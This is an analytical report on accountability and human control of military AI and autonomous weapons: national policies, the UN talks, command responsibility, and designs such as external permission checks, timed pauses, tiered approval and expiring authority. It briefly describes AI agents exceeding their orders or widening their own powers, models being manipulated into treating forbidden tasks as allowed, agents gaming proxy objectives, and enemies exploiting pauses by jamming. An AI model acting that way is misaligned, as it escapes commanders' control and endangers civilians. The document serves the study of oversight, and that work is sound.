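British policy may allow many of the same weapons as American policy, though it sounds stricter. In a 2022 policy statement, the Ministry of Defence required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry explained that this could mean supervising the system in real time or controlling it through limits set beforehand. An officer who restricts drones to one valley until noon could meet the requirement in the second way.

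Britain also says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon, and the government declined. Without a definition, Parliament can't easily tell whether a particular drone would violate this policy. The American definition has gaps, but critics can test a weapon against it.

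Since 2024, British defence organisations have also had to appoint a senior officer responsible for the safe and ethical use of AI. This gives investigators a named person to question about how a system entered service, which is useful when the fault arose long before the attack.

NATO's members agreed on six principles for military AI in 2021, including lawfulness, reliability and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles contain no general ban on autonomous weapons and no procedure comparable to the American senior review. NATO has little power to enforce them, because allied governments buy most of the weapons and decide what their own troops may do.

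Differences between national rules could matter in a joint air defence. Suppose a NATO commander orders two allied batteries to engage drones automatically, but one government requires its crews to approve every launch. That battery will fire more slowly, and the commander has to know this before deciding which battery should cover a port.

Countries that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, including Britain, must also review whether any new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Lawyers can examine a drone's design, sensors and intended use in such a review, but they can't foresee every order to use it, such as a tired colonel's decision to send it down a road full of refugees.

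### The UN weapons talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. The members decide by consensus, so one country can block any agreement. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by the end of 2026.

Before the review conference that November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

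*‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the week using reports by Politico and NPR. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates talked informally. The United States proposed five more years of discussion about optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts. Politico did not name the diplomats, and the EU had a stake in the outcome, but Britain's reported position fits its reluctance to define the weapons at all.

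Negotiators announced a compromise at 4:30 a.m. on 21 November. Members will "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons, and a group of government experts will report back in 2028. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. According to a Brazilian diplomat cited by Stanciuc, countries that wanted firm rules softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

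Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but accepted that others would view it less favorably, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Campaigners were more critical. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would no longer need Russia's consent, but without it the treaty would not bind Russia. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine or cluster munitions treaties.

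Commanders already have duties under the law of war, which forbids attacks on civilians, attacks that can't distinguish civilians from military targets, and attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The people who plan or decide on an attack must also take feasible precautions. A new treaty could make these duties more specific, for example by limiting how long a weapon may search for targets or by banning weapons that select people as targets. A court would then find it easier to judge whether a commander had left the machine too much freedom.

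### Nuclear use and the talks with China

Governments have made their strongest commitments to human control on nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use them. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision itself. The 2022 promise is wider because it also covers actions that inform the decision, such as assessing a satellite warning of incoming missiles. Under the 2024 statement, software could assess that warning and recommend a response, provided a person gave the order.

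These are political promises that no inspections verify, and the American rules have changed. A 2024 framework on AI in national security, issued with a Biden memorandum, barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from those critical nuclear actions. The White House rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance" in NSPM-11, apparently including the framework. The ban may survive in the classified annex or in nuclear orders. A December 2024 statute also makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision.

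Axios reported that after Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue with China, with the next exchange due by November. If a drone or cyber agent attacked without orders, its government could use a working channel to explain before the other retaliated, though the other government would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

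### When does a commander answer for civilian deaths?

Under command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of a war crime that subordinates committed without any order. The United States convicted Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whose troops had murdered civilians in the Philippines, on this basis in 1945. The modern version in the treaty that created the International Criminal Court requires that the commander had effective control of the forces and knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing crimes or about to do so. He must also have failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures in his power to prevent the crimes, repress them or report them for prosecution.

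Effective control means a real ability to prevent or punish crimes. A general with formal authority over a militia that ignores him may lack it. The court's judges also consider what the commander could practically have done. In 2018 they acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese leader whose fighters had committed murder and rape in the Central African Republic, on appeal, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was for him to investigate from another country. The United States, Russia, China and Israel have not joined the court, but most lawyers consider some version of command responsibility binding on every state.

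The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a narrower standard than "should have known", under which a commander was liable only if he had some information that put him on notice. The difference could decide a case involving AI, because a commander who never asked for a system's test results might be liable under the "should have known" standard but not under the narrower one.

Suppose a colonel authorises twelve drones to spend two hours finding and attacking army lorries on a road. One drone hits a bus and kills 30 evacuees. Command responsibility may not apply to the colonel, even though he commanded the unit and could have kept the drones on the ground, because it requires a crime by a subordinate. A drone can't commit a crime, and its operators may have done nothing wrong.

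If an operator recognised the bus on her screen and deliberately let the attack continue, she may have committed a war crime. The colonel would then be liable if he knew or should have known what she was about to do and failed to stop her. He could also be liable if he learned of it afterwards and suppressed the report. Command responsibility applies here as it would if she had fired a rifle, and the colonel can punish her.

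If no operator committed a crime, a prosecutor has to look at the colonel's own decision. If he had read a test report showing that the drones mistook one bus in ten for a lorry, knew that evacuees would use the road that afternoon, and launched anyway, he may have carried out an indiscriminate attack or failed to take feasible precautions. Whether he committed a war crime depends on the court. The International Criminal Court's main offence requires an intentional attack on civilians, whereas the Yugoslavia tribunal held that recklessness could be enough.

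A colonel who had the same report and didn't read it is harder to convict. The "should have known" standard applies to crimes his subordinates commit, and carelessness about his own weapon usually isn't a war crime. An American officer could still face a court martial for dereliction of duty, which covers negligence. That charge may fit what he did, but it carries far less stigma and punishment than a war crime.

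Now suppose the drones had passed good tests, but a recent update had made them worse at recognising buses and nobody had told the commander. He is probably not to blame if they hit a bus. But if he hears about it, sends up the other drones an hour later with the same software and the same orders, and they hit a second bus, he can no longer call it an accident. He cannot punish a drone, but a court could reasonably expect him to ground it, preserve its logs and warn other units.

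The knowledge may also be scattered among several people. In the Minab case, an analyst's note about the site never reached the main targeting database, so the officer approving the target may have had no reason to suspect that the note existed. A prosecutor has to prove what one person knew or should have found out, and can't do that by combining what different people knew.

### The responsibility gap

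The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that there may be nobody to hold responsible for what a truly autonomous weapon does. The programmers can say they warned the army that the machine would sometimes choose wrongly. The commander can say he could neither predict nor control what it chose. Punishing the machine would be meaningless, since it can't suffer. Sparrow thought fighting a just war requires someone to answer for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

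Critics reply that the fault can lie in the decision to deploy. If the colonel couldn't predict what the drones would attack, he had a strong reason not to launch them over a road with buses on it, and he can be held responsible for doing so. If he knew fairly well from tests what they would attack, he can be held responsible for accepting that risk. Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that the senior officers and developers who set the conditions in which the machine acted should share the responsibility.

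This reply answers most of Sparrow's argument, because armies seldom use a weapon about which they know nothing. It is weaker when everyone judged the risk acceptable. Suppose the drones choose the wrong target once in 500 attacks, less often than the human crews they replaced. If an army uses them 2,000 times, its commanders can expect about four wrong attacks, but they don't know in advance which four. If each attack was a reasonable decision, there may be nobody to convict, even though the deaths were predictable.

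Wars without AI also produce deaths for which nobody goes to prison, so a fair critic of autonomous weapons can't compare them with a justice system that catches every human mistake. In 2015 the crew of an American aircraft mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for another building and attacked it, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, reasoning that nobody had meant to hit a hospital. After the Kabul drone strike in 2021, the Pentagon punished no one.

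AI could still make this problem worse. When soldiers kill civilians deliberately, a court can at least try them. If software takes over their decisions, the same deaths look like a malfunction, and an officer who wanted them could choose loose settings and then blame a malfunction. To tell him from an officer who was merely unlucky, investigators would need the settings, the test reports and a record of who changed what.

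NSPM-11, the White House memorandum that governs American military AI, makes commanders and agency heads accountable "at every level of command" for duties concerning free speech, privacy and other civil liberties. It does little for foreign civilians in a war zone, who have to rely on the law of war and on the Pentagon's willingness to investigate itself.

A state is responsible for unlawful acts by its armed forces even if no individual is guilty of a crime, and it can owe compensation. Victims' families often struggle to obtain it because foreign governments are usually immune from ordinary lawsuits. In 1996, eight years after the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability. It never prosecuted anyone from the ship, and it had already given the captain a medal for his service in command.

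## Which arrangements would keep commanders in charge?

A court can punish an officer or compensate a family only after an attack has gone wrong. Several recent proposals aim to prevent such attacks by building a commander's limits into the machine or by changing how units train and keep records.

### A permission check outside the model

In a Modern War Institute article, Burak Oktenli describes an arrangement in which an AI model could propose an attack but not carry one out. A separate mechanism between the model and the weapon would compare each proposal with the permissions in force, such as the permitted area, hours, target types and number of shots. It would then send the command to the launcher or block it. Oktenli suggests anchoring this check in hardware that the model doesn't control.

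He wants the check outside the model because anyone who can shape what a model reads can often get it to treat a forbidden task as allowed, as the attackers did in the 2025 intrusion. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), which covers agents in general, adds that developers train agents on a measurable stand-in for what they want, and that agents sometimes satisfy the stand-in while defeating its purpose. A model's own goals are therefore a poor guide to what its commander authorised. Both works keep the model's trained refusals as a first filter. A unit could also put such a check around a supplier's model that it can't inspect.

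This kind of check would stop a cyber agent from moving on to a power company that isn't in its orders. It wouldn't protect a bus that the camera has labelled a lorry, because the request would list the target as a lorry. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, separates evidence about the state of the world from the model's proposal. For the bus, that could mean giving the check its own sensor, which adds weight and cost to a small drone. The check also needs to compare each request with what the force has already done. Otherwise, it would have passed all four permitted steps in the imaginary border crisis.

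Control engineers have older, similar methods. A "shield" blocks actions that would break a safety rule, and the Simplex method switches to a simpler, trusted program when the complicated one nears its limits. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) points out that such methods typically don't account for human capacity. For example, a check might refer a doubtful target to an operator who already has six others to review.

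### Pausing, then stopping

Under ordinary supervision, a weapon attacks unless somebody stops it. Oktenli wants the system to wait for a limited time before a high-stakes action, and to abort if it has not received authority by then. If the operator were looking at the wrong screen, the system would abort the attack rather than carry it out.

Suppose a system proposes 100 attacks, five of them on wrong targets. The operator answers in time in 80 per cent of cases and always judges correctly. If silence means consent, she stops four of the five wrong attacks, and all 95 right ones go ahead. If silence means refusal, all five wrong attacks are stopped, but so are 19 right ones. Losing 19 planned strikes to prevent one mistake may be worthwhile, because the crew can often try again the next day, but failing to intercept 19 incoming missiles would probably sink a ship.

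The pause doesn't help if the operator approves everything. For her approval to be real, she still needs time, information and the freedom to refuse, and she has to know what her approval will do. The officer who took the Patriot launchers off standby in 2003 apparently did not know what that would do.

The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a bill Adam Schiff introduced in the U.S. Senate in June, would apply a similar default to uncrewed weapons that lose communications. They could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. Russia's Molniya could meet that rule because it finishes an attack on a target its operator chose, but the V2U could not if, as Ukraine says, it selects its own targets.

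### Approval that rises with the stakes

Oktenli would let a system collect data or change position by itself, but a person would have to authorise a strike near protected civilian infrastructure. The system would also refer a decision to a person if its sensor data became less trustworthy or its proposed action didn't match its own assessment. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) is stricter. Under its rules, AI output could never directly trigger force, which, taken literally, would rule out AI in automatic missile defence. Ambiguous or high-consequence cases would automatically go to a higher level of review.

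The Blaze Media column *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare* (2026) proposes using the existing weapon control statuses for autonomous weapons. A weapon in central Tehran would be at weapons hold, with a person authorising each attack, while one in the Taiwan Strait could be at weapons tight or weapons free. Crews already know these terms. But the column assumes that few civilian ships would be in the strait, which is normally one of the world's busiest.

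Ranking actions by their stakes is also hard. A designer might let software jam a radar on its own, because jamming breaks nothing and the crew can stop it at any moment. But in the border crisis, jamming the early-warning radar was one of the steps that looked most like the start of a war. Someone who understands the political situation has to set the tiers and revise them as that situation changes.

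Even at the highest tier, the approver needs independent evidence. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports on a House bill that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years. That requirement might not have saved the school in Minab, because a commander could have met it by checking the target against the file that was wrong.

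Human sources can also agree and still be wrong. In Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all led Ramos to the same conclusion. He authorised his men to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that flags contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he would still leave the decision to a person.

### Synthesized Command and Control

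In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, Annett and Giordano argue that approving a strike at the last moment is too late, because software may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that limit the approver's choices. Requiring approval at every earlier step would lose the speed that makes AI attractive. They propose that commanders build their intent into the software beforehand, an approach they call Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm.

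Commanders would express their intent as constraints, weights and rules for adjusting control as conditions change. Annett and Giordano describe the system's behaviour as a spectrum, A(ƒ), in which ƒ is how often something changes. The mission's purpose and policy limits change slowly, so they have low frequencies, while reactions to local events have high ones. A weighting function, W(ƒ), strengthens or weakens each part of the spectrum, and the result, S(ƒ), is what the system does. For example, a commander might give fast reactions a weight of 0.2 in peacetime and 0.9 during an attack. A ship's drones would then mostly keep to their patrol plan in peacetime but move freely to meet threats during an attack.

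It isn't clear how this would control a decision to fire. A low weight can make a drone less likely to leave its route, but a missile is either launched or not, so a ban on attacking has to be a constraint rather than a weight. The article also calls S(ƒ) the system's realised behaviour in the text but "supervisory constraints" in a caption. It gives no example of weights that a commander has chosen for a real or simulated operation.

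SYNTHComm at least addresses the early narrowing of options, which the other proposals mostly don't. A commander could tell the software to rank targets higher if they are far from homes, and every list it produced would reflect that choice. But the commander has to foresee what will matter. In an earlier version of the proposal, Annett and Giordano conceded that as autonomy increases, people lose the chance to deliberate at the point of action. That version also required human checkpoints at set escalation thresholds, which would fit well with approval tiered by stakes.

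*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement based on mission command. The commander gives the machine objectives, constraints, risk thresholds and failsafes, and lets it choose the method. According to the paper, a machine can't understand these as a person would, but it can form a working model of the commander's intent.

### Names, crews, drills and records

Schiff's bill would also make a "designated commander" accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much the AI contributed. The idea is sound, but the bill defines this person as the highest-ranking officer in the chain with "operational or administrative command authority" over the weapon. That could be a four-star officer thousands of kilometres away, and operational and administrative authority often belong to different people. The bill would be more useful if it designated the officer who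 can stop the weapon, and a deputy to take over when that officer is asleep or has been killed.

Permissions should also expire. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a system in which approvers digitally sign a mission plan and the machine enforces it. The machine blocks manoeuvres outside the plan even without a radio link, and when it is out of contact, its authority lapses at limits set in the plan. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill by Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would make approvals of whole weapons expire after three years. That is a long time in AI, although the bill also requires testing after changes.

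Employing trained crews costs more than requiring signatures. If a ship needs five operators on watch around the clock in eight-hour shifts, it needs 15 operators, plus spares for illness and injury. A navy that bought drones to save money on sailors may not want to pay for these operators.

U.S. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, would require regular tests of whether operators can identify and engage targets manually. It also calls for training without satellite navigation or good communications, and for retraining tied to software updates. These measures would address Hawley's worry that crews lose skills they seldom use. But the bill requires a way to stop an attack only "when appropriate given system design", so a manufacturer could leave out the stop function and argue that it didn't suit the design.

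Drills can show whether crews would notice a bad recommendation. Some airports already test screeners by inserting false images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of passengers' bags. A military unit could insert false targets in the same way, but it would need many of them, because a crew that misses 14 per cent of false targets still has about a one-in-twenty chance of catching all 20 in a single drill. Instructors should also cut communications without warning and ask the officer on watch which permissions are still in force.

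Such drills need a physical lock on the weapons. In October 1992 the American aircraft carrier Saratoga fired two missiles at the Turkish destroyer Muavenet during an exercise and killed five people. The missile crew had not understood that the order was part of a drill.

The Cove describes an Australian commander with 90 seconds to authorise a strike that an ally's AI has recommended. Her lawyer has 30 seconds to give advice, and they have no published procedure for what to ask. The article offers five draft procedures for units to try. In one, the operator reads out the recommendation, the software's confidence, the model's identity and where its data came from, and the commander acknowledges each item. Another requires a second authority to agree to riskier strikes. In a third, the lawyer asks five questions, including whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful.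 At 10 seconds each, the questions would take 50 seconds, which is 20 more than the lawyer has. The unit would have to settle some of the answers before the recommendation arrived, or sometimes let the target go.

Good records would make it much easier to establish afterwards who authorised what. Kelly's bill requires records of the target data, the software's decision logic and the operator's actions. An investigator would also need the software version, the permissions in force and what the operator's screen showed. An attack drone destroys its own records when it explodes, so it must send copies while it still has a link. If it attacks out of contact, investigators may have only the launch settings.

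Kelly would also create a central repository of failures and near misses, modelled on aviation safety reporting. It would include cases where the software selected a wrong target but nobody attacked it. The Senate Armed Services Committee put a repository and several of the other requirements into its draft defence bill. According to Liang, the bill assigns the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. Congress had not agreed on a final bill by 17 November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

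### One ship in three states

Imagine a frigate escorting tankers through a strait. Its AI software directs eight camera drones and four armed ones, and is also connected to the ship's missile defences. A permission check sits between the software and every weapon.

| | Peacetime patrol | Missile attack | After a ceasefire |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system may do alone | Search, track, warn, and move drones within the patrol area | The same, and shoot down objects that fit the captain's missile rule | Search, track and warn, farther from the coast |
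| What the captain may authorise | Shots in self-defence, jamming | Automatic missile defence, jamming, shots at aircraft and slow drones | Shots in self-defence, automatic missile defence if the threat returns |
| What only the fleet commander may authorise | Attacks on the coast | Attacks on named launchers ashore | Jamming, attacks on the coast |
| How permission is withdrawn | It expires at the end of each watch, or any watch officer presses stop | It expires after 30 minutes unless renewed, or any watch officer presses stop | Wartime permissions expire at the ceasefire hour, and any watch officer can press stop |
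| What a drone does if its link fails | Returns to the ship | Finishes an attack that a person approved, otherwise returns | Returns with its weapon locked |

During a night patrol, a fast boat heads for a tanker, and the software proposes jamming the boat's radio. The check blocks this because jamming needs the captain's approval. She has time to hail the boat and shine a searchlight at it, and it turns away.

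A week later, war looks likely, and the captain switches on automatic missile defence as the ship comes within range of missiles on the coast. She does this early because a missile flying at 850 metres a second would be only about half a minute away when the radar detected it. Tracking it and getting an interceptor to it 10 km out would leave her less than 2 seconds to decide. The software may recommend automatic defence but must not switch it on, because it could then widen its own powers by classifying something as an attack.

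Two missiles arrive and the ship shoots them down without anyone's approval. The software then finds the launcher and proposes sending two armed drones after it. The strike needs the fleet commander's approval, and the proposal will lapse if he doesn't give it within three minutes. He asks for a current picture, sees no houses nearby and approves.

The two sides agree to a ceasefire starting at 18:00. An armed drone needs 15 minutes to reach the coast, so one that left at 17:50 would strike five minutes into the ceasefire. The permission must therefore cover the moment of impact, and the last drone must leave before 17:45. At 18:00 the ship sends a cancellation, and 11 of the 12 drones acknowledge it. Nobody can reach the twelfth, but its own clock locks its weapon at 18:00. If the lock were only in the ship's computer, the drone could still attack.

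The captain may need missile defence again, because an enemy unit might ignore the ceasefire or not hear about it. But airliners will soon return to the strait, so she should review the missile rule before switching it back on.

### What could go wrong with these arrangements?

The frigate survives partly because its captain expected an attack. If the missiles had come during the peacetime patrol, she would have had no time to switch on the automatic defence and would have lost the ship. She could leave automatic fire on in peacetime for objects that fly so fast and low that they are almost certainly missiles. This would reduce the risk of losing the ship without warning, but add a small risk of a terrible mistake.

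The bills' sponsors accept some version of this argument. Coons and Reed exempt supervised weapons that stop urgent or massed attacks by shooting at objects, not people. Kelly's bill doesn't prohibit supervised interceptors, and the House bill exempts missile defence. These exceptions don't settle what to do about the launcher ashore. If it can fire again within the fleet commander's three minutes, his pause could get people killed. He could approve attacks on particular launchers an hour ahead, but then nobody would look at a current picture just before each strike.

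An enemy could also exploit the pauses. Oktenli's *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap* describes a vehicle whose authority shrinks as trust in its sensors falls. It first slows to half speed, then heads home at quarter speed, and finally shuts off its motors. To prevent it from switching back and forth, it regains authority only after its sensors have stayed trustworthy for a set time. If that time were ten seconds, an enemy could keep the vehicle restricted by jamming it briefly every nine seconds.

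Commanders could reduce this danger by varying the length of pauses and keeping it secret, and by using sensors that don't all fail under the same jamming. They could also exempt missile defence from the rule that jamming reduces authority. An enemy who triggers a pause in a planned strike usually gains only a delay. The risk is greater when many drones refer decisions to the same few operators at once, because the enemy can then overload those operators without firing.

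Rules in software can also be wrong, and a permission check would enforce a wrong rule on every ship that had it. Oktenli used a program to check 48,751 states of his design for eight safety properties. This kind of test can show that a design obeys its rules, but not that the rules suit a strait with rescue helicopters. A captain therefore needs some way to override a bad rule, but an override could also allow the actions that the check was meant to prevent. One compromise would let her override limits on defending the ship, with a second officer's agreement if there is time, but not the ban on attacking the coast.

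Approval at design time has a different weakness, because the people who set the limits may be years and thousands of kilometres away from the fight. This is a serious problem for SYNTHComm, which moves much of a commander's authority into the design. In a navy, engineers and lawyers could set the outer limits before the ship sails, and the captain could narrow them for each strait and each night. The captain would then be deciding only hours before an engagement. That seems close enough when the target is a missile flying just above the waves, but not when it is a vehicle on a road that refugees might start using in the meantime.

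### Tests so far

Aegis rules, Patriot settings and control statuses have been used for decades, and their record includes the fatal mistakes of 2003. There is far less evidence about the newer proposals.

Oktenli reports 350 simulated runs of his shrinking-authority design under seven kinds of attack or interference. The vehicle took unsafe actions 3.4 per cent of the time, compared with 18.7 per cent using Simplex switching and 42.3 per cent using a simple on-off threshold. He designed the system and has filed provisional patents on it, so an independent test would be more convincing. For the next stage, he has asked DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to consider 75 trials on a small rover built from $484 of parts. He defines an unsafe action in those trials as exceeding the permitted speed or turn rate. If the simulations used the same definition, they don't show that the system would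 choose better targets.

SYNTHComm is still a written framework. *A Framework for Adaptive Human-AI Teaming in Military Contexts* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, September 2026) sets out what commanders, staffs and AI would each do at every stage of the US Army's planning process. This makes the idea easier to test, but the paper doesn't test it. *Law at the Speed of AI* uses a fictional search-and-rescue drone as its example and leaves lethal weapons to a later paper. The Cove's procedures are drafts for units to try.

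A navy could try much of the frigate's arrangement now, with unarmed drones and its existing software. It could announce a mock ceasefire, jam a few of the links, and count how many drones still had permission to attack a minute later.
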